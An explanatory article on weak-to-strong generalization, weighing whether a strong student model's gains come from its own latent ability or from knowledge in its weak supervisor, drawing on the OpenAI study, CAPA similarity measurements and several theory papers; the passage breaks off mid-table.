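# Where weak-to-strong gains come from: the supervisor's own knowledge or the student's latent ability

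## The weak-to-strong experiment and the two explanations of its gains

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to become more accurate than the less capable model whose answers it was trained on. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used small language models to train much larger ones, and in nearly every setting they tried, the large model became more accurate than the small one that trained it. This seems odd because training pushed the large model to agree with the small one, mistakes included, and perfect agreement would have made the two equally accurate. Researchers have since offered several conflicting explanations of where the extra accuracy comes from.

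Developers steer models such as ChatGPT partly through human judgement. People compare a model's replies, and training moves the model toward the replies they prefer. That works while people can tell a good reply from a bad one. It is much less clear what happens once a model writes, in an example from Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, a million lines of complicated code that no reviewer can follow. Nobody could study that problem directly, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the more capable AI, and measured how much of the large model's ability the small model's supervision brought out. How far the result applies to human supervisors depends a good deal on what causes it.

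### How the experiment works

In pre-training, a language model adjusts its weights to predict each next word in an enormous body of text. It learns grammar, facts and a range of skills, but isn't trained for any particular task. Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on one task, using labeled examples. In one of the OpenAI team's tasks, each example is a science question with a proposed answer, labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Labels usually come from people who know the answers. Labels that a model or a rule produces instead are called pseudolabels, and some of them will be wrong.

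For each language task Burns and colleagues split the training examples in half and then made three models.

1. They fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on the first half, with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. It then labelled the second half, which it had not seen. On the language tasks its pseudolabels are probabilities (0.8 that this answer is correct, say) rather than flat verdicts.
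2. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained model on the second half, using only the supervisor's pseudolabels. This is the strong student. Even the decision about when to stop training rested on agreement with pseudolabels, so no correct label entered the student's training.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on correct labels. This is the ceiling model, and its accuracy serves as an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task.

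Each model then answered test questions with known answers. A fourth model, the initial student, is also useful to consider. It is the large model before any fine-tuning on the task, and researchers can score it by putting the test question into a prompt.

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

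performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 70% on the test, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its score is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would also get 70%, for a score of 0. A student that did as well with pseudolabels as with correct labels would score 1, and one that got 66% would score −0.2.

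This formula doesn't include the student's performance before fine-tuning. If the large model in the example had scored 82% before fine-tuning, the training would have lowered its performance by two points, and the formula would still give 0.5. Similarly, in the chess experiments, students of much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than a model of the same size that had received no fine-tuning.

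The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) reports a case where the supervisor, Mistral-7B, scored 0.894 on a sentence-completion test and the ceiling model, Llama 3 8B, scored 0.891, so there was no gap to recover and the ratio is meaningless. The ratio can also exceed 1, because the ceiling is only an estimate. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), an improved training method raised the share of the gap that a Llama 3 70B student recovered on school maths problems from 7% to 120%. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, so the whole gap was under six percentage points.

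### What the experiments found

All the models in the OpenAI study came from one family. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pre-training data, and their pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019.

Burns and colleagues tested three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 public language benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions on which random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The second was chess puzzles, where the model must find the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which a model learns from OpenAI's own ChatGPT data to predict which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

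| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student, same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | The share rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when the two models are close in size | The share falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Poor throughout |

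The best-known figure is that GPT-4, trained on the labels of a GPT-2-level supervisor, typically recovered about half of the gap on the language tasks, but results varied widely. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median was nearer 25%, and an extra training term that let the student keep its own confident answers raised it to nearly 80%. Plain fine-tuning did worst on reward modelling, the task closest to what developers do when they align a chatbot. Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling among the questions they could not answer, so an explanation of the gains should help explain why they are sometimes so small.

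The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student. It set aside four of its 25 language datasets, on which all three models were nearly perfect, and the student beat its supervisor on each of the other 21. Unlike in the original experiment, EleutherAI scored models by how well they ranked correct examples above incorrect ones rather than by plain accuracy, included a version of the confidence term in its standard recipe, and used two models from different developers, which had not learned from the same text.

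Other work on open models finds real but uneven gains. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* reports that the share recovered on maths tasks ranged from 7% to 66% before any improvement to the method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested a Qwen pair on chat preferences, a public task similar to the reward-modelling one. After seven days of tuning earlier methods by hand, their best score was 0.23. A group of AI agents then reached 0.97 on the same problem, so a low score may be due as much to the training method as to the labels. However, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that a method from the agents brought no significant improvement on a production-scale model. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the kind of data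 changed between training and testing, plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors.

### Where the extra accuracy could come from

From the start, Burns and colleagues attributed the gains to the student's latent ability, which it acquires in pre-training but does not show until training or prompting brings it out. They reasoned that a model that can write complicated code probably has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor's labels don't need to teach the student anything new, only indicate which of its abilities the task calls for. On this account, fine-tuning on weak labels elicits the latent ability, and mistakes in the labels do limited harm because the student picks up the real task more easily than the supervisor's particular errors (Burns and colleagues describe how "salient" the task is to the student).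 Theoretical work often assumes that the student has this latent ability. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), for instance, starts from a strong model that has already learned the features relevant to the task.

The second explanation, proposed by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, is that part of the gain comes from complementary knowledge, meaning what the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong. A less accurate supervisor can still have such knowledge, because two models that each get half of a test right may do so on entirely different questions. On this account, the student learns some of the supervisor's knowledge from its labels and combines it with its own. This predicts larger gains from pairs that make different mistakes, which Goel and colleagues checked with a measure they designed of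 how much two models' errors overlap.

The invented figures can also show how a test could separate the two explanations. On a test of 1,000 questions, the supervisor gets 700 right and the ceiling model gets 900 right. If both get the same 650 right, the ceiling model alone gets another 250 right, the supervisor alone gets another 50 right, and both get the remaining 50 wrong.

If the gains come from latent ability, the student should be right on many of the 250 questions that the supervisor gets wrong and the ceiling model gets right. The student is unlikely to have learned those answers from the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling model's success indicates that the large model can answer these questions. On the 50 questions that only the supervisor gets right, the student should do no better than it would have without that supervisor.

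If the gains come from complementary knowledge, the evidence would be in those 50 questions, which the large model got wrong even when trained on correct labels. A student that gets them right has presumably learned something from its teacher, though a few right answers would not be enough to show this, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Both explanations could be true at once, in which case the dispute is over how much of the gain each one accounts for.

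The 650 shared questions are harder to assign to either explanation. The initial student will have got some of them wrong, and when the trained student gets one of these right, the supervisor may have taught it the answer or only drawn out what it already knew. The ceiling model's score is also an imperfect measure of what the large model learned in pre-training, because fine-tuning on correct labels may have taught it something new.

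A third group of explanations holds that the student's structure keeps it from reproducing some of the supervisor's errors, so fitting the labels imperfectly is itself an improvement. This requires neither hidden answers in the student nor special knowledge in the supervisor. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) argued that the gain roughly equals the misfit, the disagreement that remains between student and supervisor after training. They do assume that the student's internal representation of the data is better than the supervisor's, which moves their explanation somewhat closer to the latent-ability view. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tries to do without such an advantage and examines whether a student with exactly its teacher's capacity, trained by the same rule, could still surpass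 the teacher.

The supervisor is weak in size and pre-training, but it has been trained on correct labels for the task (50,000 solved puzzles for chess), while the student has seen none. The supervisor may therefore well be the better model at the start. Goel and colleagues studied 15 language tasks and 12 model pairs, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The initial student averaged 75.1%, and the supervisor scored 4.1 points higher. So the supervisor starts with some knowledge that the student lacks. In the OpenAI experiments, where both models had the same pre-training data, most of that knowledge must have come from the correct labels. In EleutherAI's pair, some could also have come from different pre-training data.

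The supervisor might know only what the task is and which of several defensible answers the dataset's makers count as correct. That would be consistent with the latent-ability view, because elicitation means telling the student what is wanted. The supervisor might also know things about particular questions that the large model would not have produced, however well the task was explained to it. The complementary-knowledge view requires this second kind of knowledge.

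## The case that the student already had the ability

On the elicitation view, the supervisor's labels need only show the student which of its existing abilities to use. In pre-training, the student had to predict text that included science questions and their answers, excuses that people accepted or rejected, and programs next to descriptions of what they do. But because its task was only to continue the text, pre-training did not require it to report whether an answer is right.

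On this view, the student does not become a copy of its supervisor because the real task is more salient to it than the supervisor's errors. The rule "say whether the answer is correct" fits most of the labels, while "say what this small model would say" fits all of them, so with unlimited data the student would learn the second rule. But fine-tuning is short, and a student that already represents correctness needs only a small change to its weights to follow the first rule. Burns and colleagues say that how to define salience well is still an open question, so their experiments measure several proxies for it.

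One of their headline results supports this view. The confidence term, which greatly helped the largest students on the language tasks, adds no new labels. It mixes the supervisor's labels with the student's own answers, rounded to yes or no, and for the largest students the student's answers get up to three quarters of the weight. The method does assume that half the examples in each batch should be labelled yes, but this assumption had little effect on most tasks. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something in the student.

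### Prompting and the problem of leaked answers

If the ability is already there, it should be possible to bring it out without any training. Burns and colleagues tried this with prompts on seven of their 22 language tasks. For the science questions, the prompt gave the model a question and an answer and asked for a 1 if the answer was correct and a 0 if not. A second version added five solved examples. When those examples had correct labels, most models did poorly, but accuracy improved sharply with size, and on many of the tasks the largest models came close to the accuracy they reached when fine-tuned on correct labels. Five examples cannot teach a model much science, so the largest models must have had most of the ability beforehand.

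The team then had the weak supervisor label the five examples. Accuracy was lower than with correct labels, but the drop was smaller when the supervisor was better. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence term generally did better than both.

The fall in accuracy is not clear evidence that the supervisor's knowledge matters, because we would expect it whether the examples only identified the task or did more. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time will get all five examples right only about one time in six, and one or two wrong answers in a prompt make the task less clear.

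A more serious worry is what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in the test almost certainly appear in some form in the pretraining text, along with answers that people wrote. A model that draws on them does have the ability, but it got that ability from humans. A future model could not learn a skill beyond that of any human this way, and such a skill might be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage inflates the results of prompting more than those of fine-tuning.

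To get around the problem, Burns and colleagues ran a small experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pre-trained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with known categories. They then used AlexNet's labels to train a linear probe on each student. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations while the model stays fixed.

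| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy with AlexNet's labels | Accuracy with correct labels | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This is probably the cleanest case for elicitation in the original study. The students' representations of the photographs did not change during the experiment, so whatever lets them tell apart two objects that AlexNet confuses was there before AlexNet labelled anything. AlexNet supplied the names of the categories. A competing explanation for the gains is that a weighted sum of fixed activations may be unable to reproduce all of AlexNet's mistakes.

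### Making the task easier to find

The elicitation view also predicts that making the task more salient to the student should improve the result, even if the weak labels stay the same. Burns and colleagues tested this on reward modelling, where plain weak-to-strong training recovered only about a tenth of the gap. In a step they call generative fine-tuning, they took OpenAI's comparison data, removed the record of which reply people had preferred, and trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, including the worst ones. Earlier work had found that a language model trained further on online reviews comes to represent internally whether a review is favourable, and the team hoped for a similar effect with good and bad replies.

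After this step, the same kind of weak supervision recovered roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more of the gap. The comparison was fair because the ceiling model had the same extra training. When the team also stopped training at the point of highest true accuracy, the share reached 30 to 40%, in the range of the language and chess results, though this is cheating because it requires correct labels.

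So a student can learn more from weak labels after training that contains no preference labels. However, humans or stronger models wrote some of the replies, and the team concedes that a form of leakage may have contributed here too. A model that reads thousands of good replies may learn something new about what a good reply looks like. The ceiling model also improved, which suggests that the extra text did more than help the student interpret the weak labels.

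The third test used linear probes on language tasks. If a probe can recover the correct answers from the model's last layer of activations, the model represents the task in a form that is very easy to use. Burns and colleagues first trained probes with correct labels on the strong model before any fine-tuning, and got an average accuracy of 72%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning the model on weak labels and then training a probe on it with correct labels gave 78%, which closed 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%.

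Training on labels with mistakes had thus made the correct answers easier to read off the model's activations. The 78% was also noticeably higher than the weakly trained student's own accuracy, so the student represented more of the truth internally than its answers showed. Burns and colleagues point to a related finding by Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) that models trained on biased labels gave biased answers but still represented the right concept well. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that, for every language concept it examined, probes did better after weak-label training.

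The probe results support the weaker version of the elicitation view but count against the strongest. A probe on the untouched model scored ten points below fine-tuning, so the correct answers could not simply be read from the final layer. The supervisor had also learned from correct labels, so its own labels carried a good deal of information about the truth. The rise from 72% to 78% may mean that the weak labels made a concept the student already had more prominent, or that they taught the student part of it. The team's comparison of five set-ups cannot show which explanation is right. One way to find out how much of the concept was there beforehand is to train probes on models saved at successive points in pre-training, as *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) does.

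### The same premise with a different verdict on fine-tuning

Someone can accept that the student has the ability and still doubt that fine-tuning on weak labels is a good way to bring it out. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, model a language model as a mixture of K "concepts", each of them a way of answering:

P(answer | question) = α₁ P₁(answer | question) + … + α_K P_K(answer | question)

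The weights α give the share of the time the model uses each concept. Aligning the model means moving all the weight to one desired concept. The weak model already uses that concept but carries it out badly, while the strong model can carry it out well but spreads its weight over the others.

Their running example is a request to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model, Falcon 7B, replied in a pirate's voice that it was John Wayne, but the right answer is Paul Newman. After the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Falcon's replies, GPT-3.5 picked up the voice and some of Falcon's incompetence. Asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it said in pirate speech that it would come up with rhymes but gave none, although the unmodified GPT-3.5 handles the same question easily.

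Somerstep and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified linear model. Let η stand for how strongly training holds the student to its starting point. The student's expected squared error is then at least

(1/(1+η))² × (supervisor's squared bias) + (η/(1+η))² × (initial student's squared bias)

plus a third term that is never negative. With η at zero, the student takes on the supervisor's bias in full. With η very large, it stays as it was. Any setting in between keeps some of each, and more data does not remove it. The bound does leave room for a student that is better than its supervisor, since at η = 1 each bias counts for only a quarter. It rules out a student that gets the task fully right.

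Their remedy is to delay fine-tuning the strong model. They put some of Falcon's question-and-answer pairs into GPT-3.5's prompt, ask it the training questions again, and fine-tune it on its new answers. With this method, GPT-3.5 answered the film question in a pirate's voice and named Paul Newman. Falcon's answer to that question was wrong, so the name cannot have come from it. One exchange is little evidence of how often this works, but it clearly illustrates the elicitation view.

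The result seems to conflict with the OpenAI experiments, where plain fine-tuning did produce gains, but a difference in the tasks may explain this. The OpenAI language tasks have yes-or-no answers, so a student that leans only slightly towards the truth still gets the question right. Somerstep and colleagues study continuous outputs, which they note lack the clear separation between classes that training from imperfect labels often relies on.

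### What a partly informed student can learn

In that model the student masters every concept beforehand and needs only to find the right one. Ryoya Awano and Taiji Suzuki, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a student that knows less. They represent a prompt together with a reply as a list x of d numbers, which is a point in a space with d dimensions, and suppose that the true quality of the reply is a sum of K parts, one for each task:

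r*(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction in the space, and learning a task means finding its direction. For example, the score on task 1 depends only on how far the point x lies along θ₁.

Pre-training gives the student a smaller subspace, with s dimensions, that contains the direction of the target task, but not the direction itself. This is like knowing that an arrow lies flat on the floor without knowing which way it points. To support this assumption, Awano and Suzuki cite work that extracted low-dimensional representations of more than 500 concepts from large AI models. In other theories, such as *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student's advantage is a more capable architecture.

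Training then goes as follows.

1. The student generates an input. Because of its pre-training, nearly all its inputs lie in the subspace for the target task.
2. The supervisor, a small network whose neurons point almost exactly along the target direction, scores the input.
3. The algorithm limits the score to a narrow range and transforms it, replacing each score z with z·eᶻ.
4. Each neuron in the student turns slightly, by an amount that depends on the transformed score. The algorithm then discards the input and starts again.

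The theorem states that after about s^(3/2) inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors, a fixed fraction of the student's neurons for the target task point almost exactly along the target direction. This estimate does not depend on d, the size of the full space.

The first reason the subspace makes learning much easier is that a neuron starts out better aligned with the target direction. Alignment here means the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they match. A random direction in a space with n dimensions has an alignment of around 1/√n with any other, so going from a million dimensions to a thousand raises it from 0.001 to about 0.03. This helps a lot because a neuron turns faster the better aligned it already is.

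The second is the transformation in step 3. On raw scores, a neuron's rate of improvement is proportional to its alignment raised to the power p − 1, where p is a number above 2 that describes how hard the target function's direction is to find. If p is 4, an alignment of 0.03 makes that factor about 0.00003. With the transformed score, the rate is proportional to the alignment itself, so the alignment grows exponentially. This works only for even target functions, which take the same value at x and −x.

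Suppose d is 1,000,000, s is 1,000 and p is 4. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the student needs about 32,000 inputs. Standard gradient descent in the full space would need about d^(p−1), or 10¹⁸. Even the best possible method needs around d, or a million, if it draws its inputs at random from the full space. The student needs fewer than that whenever s is smaller than d^(2/3), which is 10,000 here.

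The exponent is 3/2 rather than 1 because a few inputs fall outside the subspace. Each of these inputs can move a neuron well out of the subspace, and the proof has to use steps smaller by a factor of about √s to keep that harmless.

The advantage of the learner with weak labels comes from its inputs and from the transformation, not from weak labels being better than correct ones. It receives inputs that the student itself generated, while the learner with correct labels receives random inputs from the full space. The guarantee only gets stronger as the supervisor's error shrinks, so correct labels on the student's own inputs should do at least as well. The set-up also differs from the OpenAI one, in which the supervisor labelled a fixed set of questions.

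### How the student keeps its other abilities

Awano and Suzuki also show that the student keeps its other skills. A neuron that belongs to another task and points mostly outside the target task's subspace barely responds to the training inputs, because almost all of them lie in that subspace. Its loss of alignment is at most on the order of three small quantities: its squared overlap with the subspace, the error to within which the target task is learned, and a noise term. This requires the other task to have considerably more neurons than the target task, much less weight in the overall reward, or some combination of the two.

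Standard fine-tuning on random inputs lacks this protection. A neuron for a related task usually starts out better aligned with the target direction than the target task's own neurons, because those begin in random positions. It therefore turns toward the target first and loses its old direction before the student has learned the new task.

In a simulation with d = 1,024 and s = 128, the two tasks' directions had an alignment of 0.3. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the target neurons that started in a favourable position reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the other task's neurons kept an alignment of about 1.0 with their own. Under standard fine-tuning, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target. The simulation supports the claim about forgetting,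 but it is a poor test of the claim that the student can beat every method that works in the full space, because s is slightly more than d^(2/3), which is about 102.

### What the supervisor still has to supply

The subspace narrows the search, but nothing in the student identifies the target direction within it. That information comes from the supervisor, which had to learn it first. Awano and Suzuki calculate that a supervisor that starts from the same subspace and learns the target task from correctly scored random inputs needs about d^(p/2) × s^((p−2)/2) of them. In the example above that is 10¹⁵ inputs, while the student needs only 32,000 because the supervisor has already found the target direction.

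The other limit is on accuracy. The theorem applies only when the target error is at least as large as the largest of three errors: the supervisor's error in its scores, its error in alignment, and the share of inputs that stray from the subspace. The paper concludes that the student cannot do better than this, although the theorem doesn't strictly rule out a lower error. Either way, it does not show a student outperforming its supervisor on the task the supervisor taught. The student comes out ahead because it keeps its other skills, which the specialised supervisor never had. In the OpenAI experiments, the student became more accurate than its supervisor on the same task, which the theorem does not explain.

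Even the claim about other skills is limited, because the proof covers the directions of the first-layer neurons but not the second layer, which combines them into an answer. Awano and Suzuki note that the supervisor's scores contain no signal about the other tasks, so fitting the second layer to those scores by ordinary regression would push the weights on the other tasks' neurons to zero. They suggest that penalizing movement away from the starting weights might prevent this.

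"Elicitation" therefore covers at least two different claims. One is that the student only has to pick one concept out of a thousand it has already mastered, which takes about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. The other is that it has to pick a direction in a subspace with a thousand dimensions, which takes 999 numbers. That is far fewer than the 999,999 needed in a million dimensions, but it is still a lot to learn from a supervisor, and the student can pick up an error in any of them. In the first case, a clear description of the task could replace the supervisor. The largest OpenAI models came close to that case on many of the seven language tasks, where an instruction and five correct examples did nearly as well as full fine-tuning. The same prompts fell well short with smaller models.

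## The case that the supervisor adds knowledge of its own

Goel and colleagues argue that a supervisor's labels often do more than show the student which task to do. They begin by noting that a student that gets 60% of questions right can reach 75% after training by a supervisor that gets 70% right. This gain is less surprising if the two models get different questions right, which their overall scores don't show.

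Suppose the supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the student answers 60, and the student reaches 75 after training on the supervisor's labels. If the student's original 60 correct answers were all among the supervisor's 70, the student must have found at least five correct answers that neither model gave before, presumably through some latent ability. If the two models' mistakes are instead unrelated, both get 42 questions right, the supervisor alone gets 28, the student alone gets 18, and neither gets the other 12. The student could then reach 75 without any latent ability by keeping its own 60 correct answers and learning 15 of the supervisor's 28.

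The student can't do this by copying answers, because it never sees the supervisor's answers to the test questions. It would have to learn something from the training labels that also helps with new questions.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

To test the idea, Goel and colleagues needed a number for how far two models' mistakes overlap. A raw count of agreements won't do, because two accurate models agree most of the time whatever they know. They built on error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced to find out whether image classifiers and people go wrong on the same pictures:

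error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. Chance agreement is the share expected if the models kept their accuracies but their mistakes were unrelated. For accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂).

If two models with 90% accuracy made their mistakes independently, they would both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Their actual agreement can exceed that by at most 18 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, each model gets 100 wrong, and the score depends on how many of those mistakes they share.

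| Questions both get wrong | Questions both get right | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 100% | 1 |
| 50 | 850 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 810 | 82% | 0 |
| 0 | 800 | 80% | −0.11 |

A score of 0 means that the models overlap as much as chance predicts. The last row shows a limit of the measure. Two models with 90% accuracy can't score below −0.11 however different they are, while two models with 50% accuracy can score anything from −1 to 1.

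In the original study, image classifiers with quite different designs made very similar mistakes. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, their mistakes matched people's hardly more than chance would predict. Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar mistakes are necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems work the same way.

Goel and colleagues saw two problems with using this measure on language models. It counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, so two models that are always wrong but never give the same answer get a perfect score of 1. It also uses only each model's top answer, although a language model assigns a probability to every option.

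Their replacement is CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement. The formula is the same, but both kinds of agreement have new definitions. For observed agreement, one multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, adds up the products, and averages the result over all questions. This is how often the models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement becomes

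p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × average of 1 ÷ (number of options − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. With four options, two models at 90% have a chance agreement of about 81.3% rather than 82%, because two models that are both wrong would pick the same wrong option only a third of the time.

The probabilities matter when a model is nearly undecided. Suppose one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, so error consistency counts this as disagreement whenever one of them is right. If the first model gave 99% and 1% instead, and the second still gave 51% and 49%, error consistency would count this as full agreement. CAPA's observed agreement is almost the same for both pairs, about 0.50 for the first and 0.51 for the second.

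Researchers can measure observed agreement without knowing the correct answers, but CAPA also uses chance agreement, which depends on how accurate the models are. Using CAPA to choose a supervisor for questions that no one can answer reliably would therefore require a sample of questions with known answers.

The team also used CAPA outside weak-to-strong training and found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice test (51% against 41%).

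### The experiment

Goel and colleagues reused EleutherAI's code for weak-to-strong training. Their four supervisors were Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-2, and their three students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the OpenAI study, for a total of 180 runs. The tasks include answering science questions, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and classifying the sentiment of tweets, all in the two-answer form the OpenAI team used.

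Each task had up to 10,000 training questions. As in the original experiment, the team randomly assigned half to the supervisor and half to the student. The student's training included the OpenAI team's confidence term. Before this training, the team measured CAPA between the supervisor and the student on 1,000 separate questions. Afterwards, they measured the student's gain on up to 5,000 other test questions.

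They define the gain as the trained student's accuracy minus the initial student's, unlike the performance gap recovered, which starts from the supervisor's accuracy. To score the initial student, they trained a small classifier to turn its activations into a choice between the two answers. Training it takes some labelled examples, so their initial student is not quite the untouched model.

| Model | Average accuracy | Points above the initial student |
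|---|---|---|
| Initial student | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | 4.1 |
| Trained student | 82.5% | 7.4 |
| Ceiling model | 86.3% | 11.2 |
| Either the supervisor or the ceiling model is right | 89.2% | 14.1 |

More than half of the student's 7.4-point gain only brings it level with its supervisor. On these averages, the student recovered about 46% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, close to the OpenAI team's typical result for GPT-4.

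These figures leave out some runs that went badly. The team first tried three more supervisors (SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B), which on some tasks were less accurate than the initial student. Training on their labels then made the student worse. The team dropped these supervisors from the analysis, along with a sentence-completion task on which supervisors and students often scored below 60%. The averages therefore describe supervisors that mostly had something to teach. The failed runs are some evidence that the supervisor's knowledge matters, though the elicitation view also predicts that poor enough labels will do harm.

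### Similarity before training and gain after it

Across the 180 runs, the student gained less when the initial student's mistakes were more like the supervisor's. The correlation was −0.85, where −1 would put all the points on one falling line. Taken at face value, differences in similarity account for about 72% of the variation in gains.

Accuracy alone could explain much of this correlation. A supervisor that is far more accurate than its student will often disagree with it and has more to teach it. When the team controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation shrank to −0.35. This was still statistically significant, but it means similarity accounts for only about 12% of the variation that the accuracy gap leaves unexplained.

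When accuracies stay fixed, a lower CAPA score between student and supervisor means that the supervisor can correct the student more often, but can also mislead it more often. A rough calculation illustrates this, using the experiment's average accuracies of 75.1% for the student and 79.2% for the supervisor and treating each answer as simply right or wrong. If their error consistency is 0.5, only the supervisor is right on about 11% of questions, and only the student is right on about 7%. If their mistakes are unrelated, those shares rise to about 20% and 16%.

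It is harder to show that the correlation comes from the supervisor's knowledge. CAPA compares the supervisor with the student as it behaves before training, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure knowledge the student has but doesn't show. Suppose a student learned a subject in pre-training but gives each answer a probability of 50% until it has seen what the task is. Its CAPA score with every supervisor is 0, and its accuracy rises a great deal once weak labels make the task clear. The elicitation view therefore also predicts low similarity before training and a large gain after it.

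Most of the variation is also between tasks. For any given task, the 12 pairs had similar CAPA scores, so the 180 runs are closer to 15 independent observations. The correlation shows that some tasks combine dissimilar mistakes with large gains. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer kept the task and switched to a supervisor that made different mistakes, which is the comparison a developer would care about. Goel and colleagues accept that they have shown a correlation and not a cause. They say that showing a cause would require a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable, and that nobody has a good way to do this.

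Even so, similarity before training can be used to forecast the gain, whereas the misfit in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is known only after training. Similarity may also help explain why gains vary so much from task to task, which Burns and colleagues left open. It can't yet explain the poor results on reward modelling, since none of the 15 tasks resembles it. If the finding holds generally, gains may shrink over time, because Goel and colleagues also find that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

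Theory gives another reason to be careful about choosing supervisors by their mistakes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn linearly, meaning that training on a blend of two supervisors' labels produces the same blend of the students trained on each. They prove that a supervisor's value to such a student depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student takes on. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student does better when most of the supervisors' error lies in a direction that it cannot represent and so does not copy.

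Li and Cai also construct two cases in which the supervisors' answers to every question are the same but the correct answers differ. A student trained by the first supervisor does better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other, and the two cases cannot be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data. Their proofs cover linear learners rather than fine-tuned language models, and are mainly about combining several supervisors. But CAPA has the same gap, because it considers the student's answers before training but not which errors the student will absorb.

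### Sorting the test questions by who gets them right

The correlation can't separate the supervisor's knowledge from the student's latent ability, so Goel and colleagues added a more direct test using the ceiling model. They trained this model on the same half of the questions as the supervisor, with the same correct labels, so the two models differed in size and pre-training but not in how they were taught the task. The team reasons that if the supervisor gets a question right that the ceiling model gets wrong, it must be because of something the supervisor learned in its own pre-training.

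They sorted the questions into four groups and measured the trained student's accuracy on each, for both the test questions and the training questions whose supervisor labels the student had seen.

| Who is right | Student's accuracy, test questions | Student's accuracy, training questions | How Goel and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and ceiling model | 97.2% | 98.5% | Could come from either model's knowledge or from the correct labels |
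| Ceiling model only | 71.9% | 56.4% | Elicitation |
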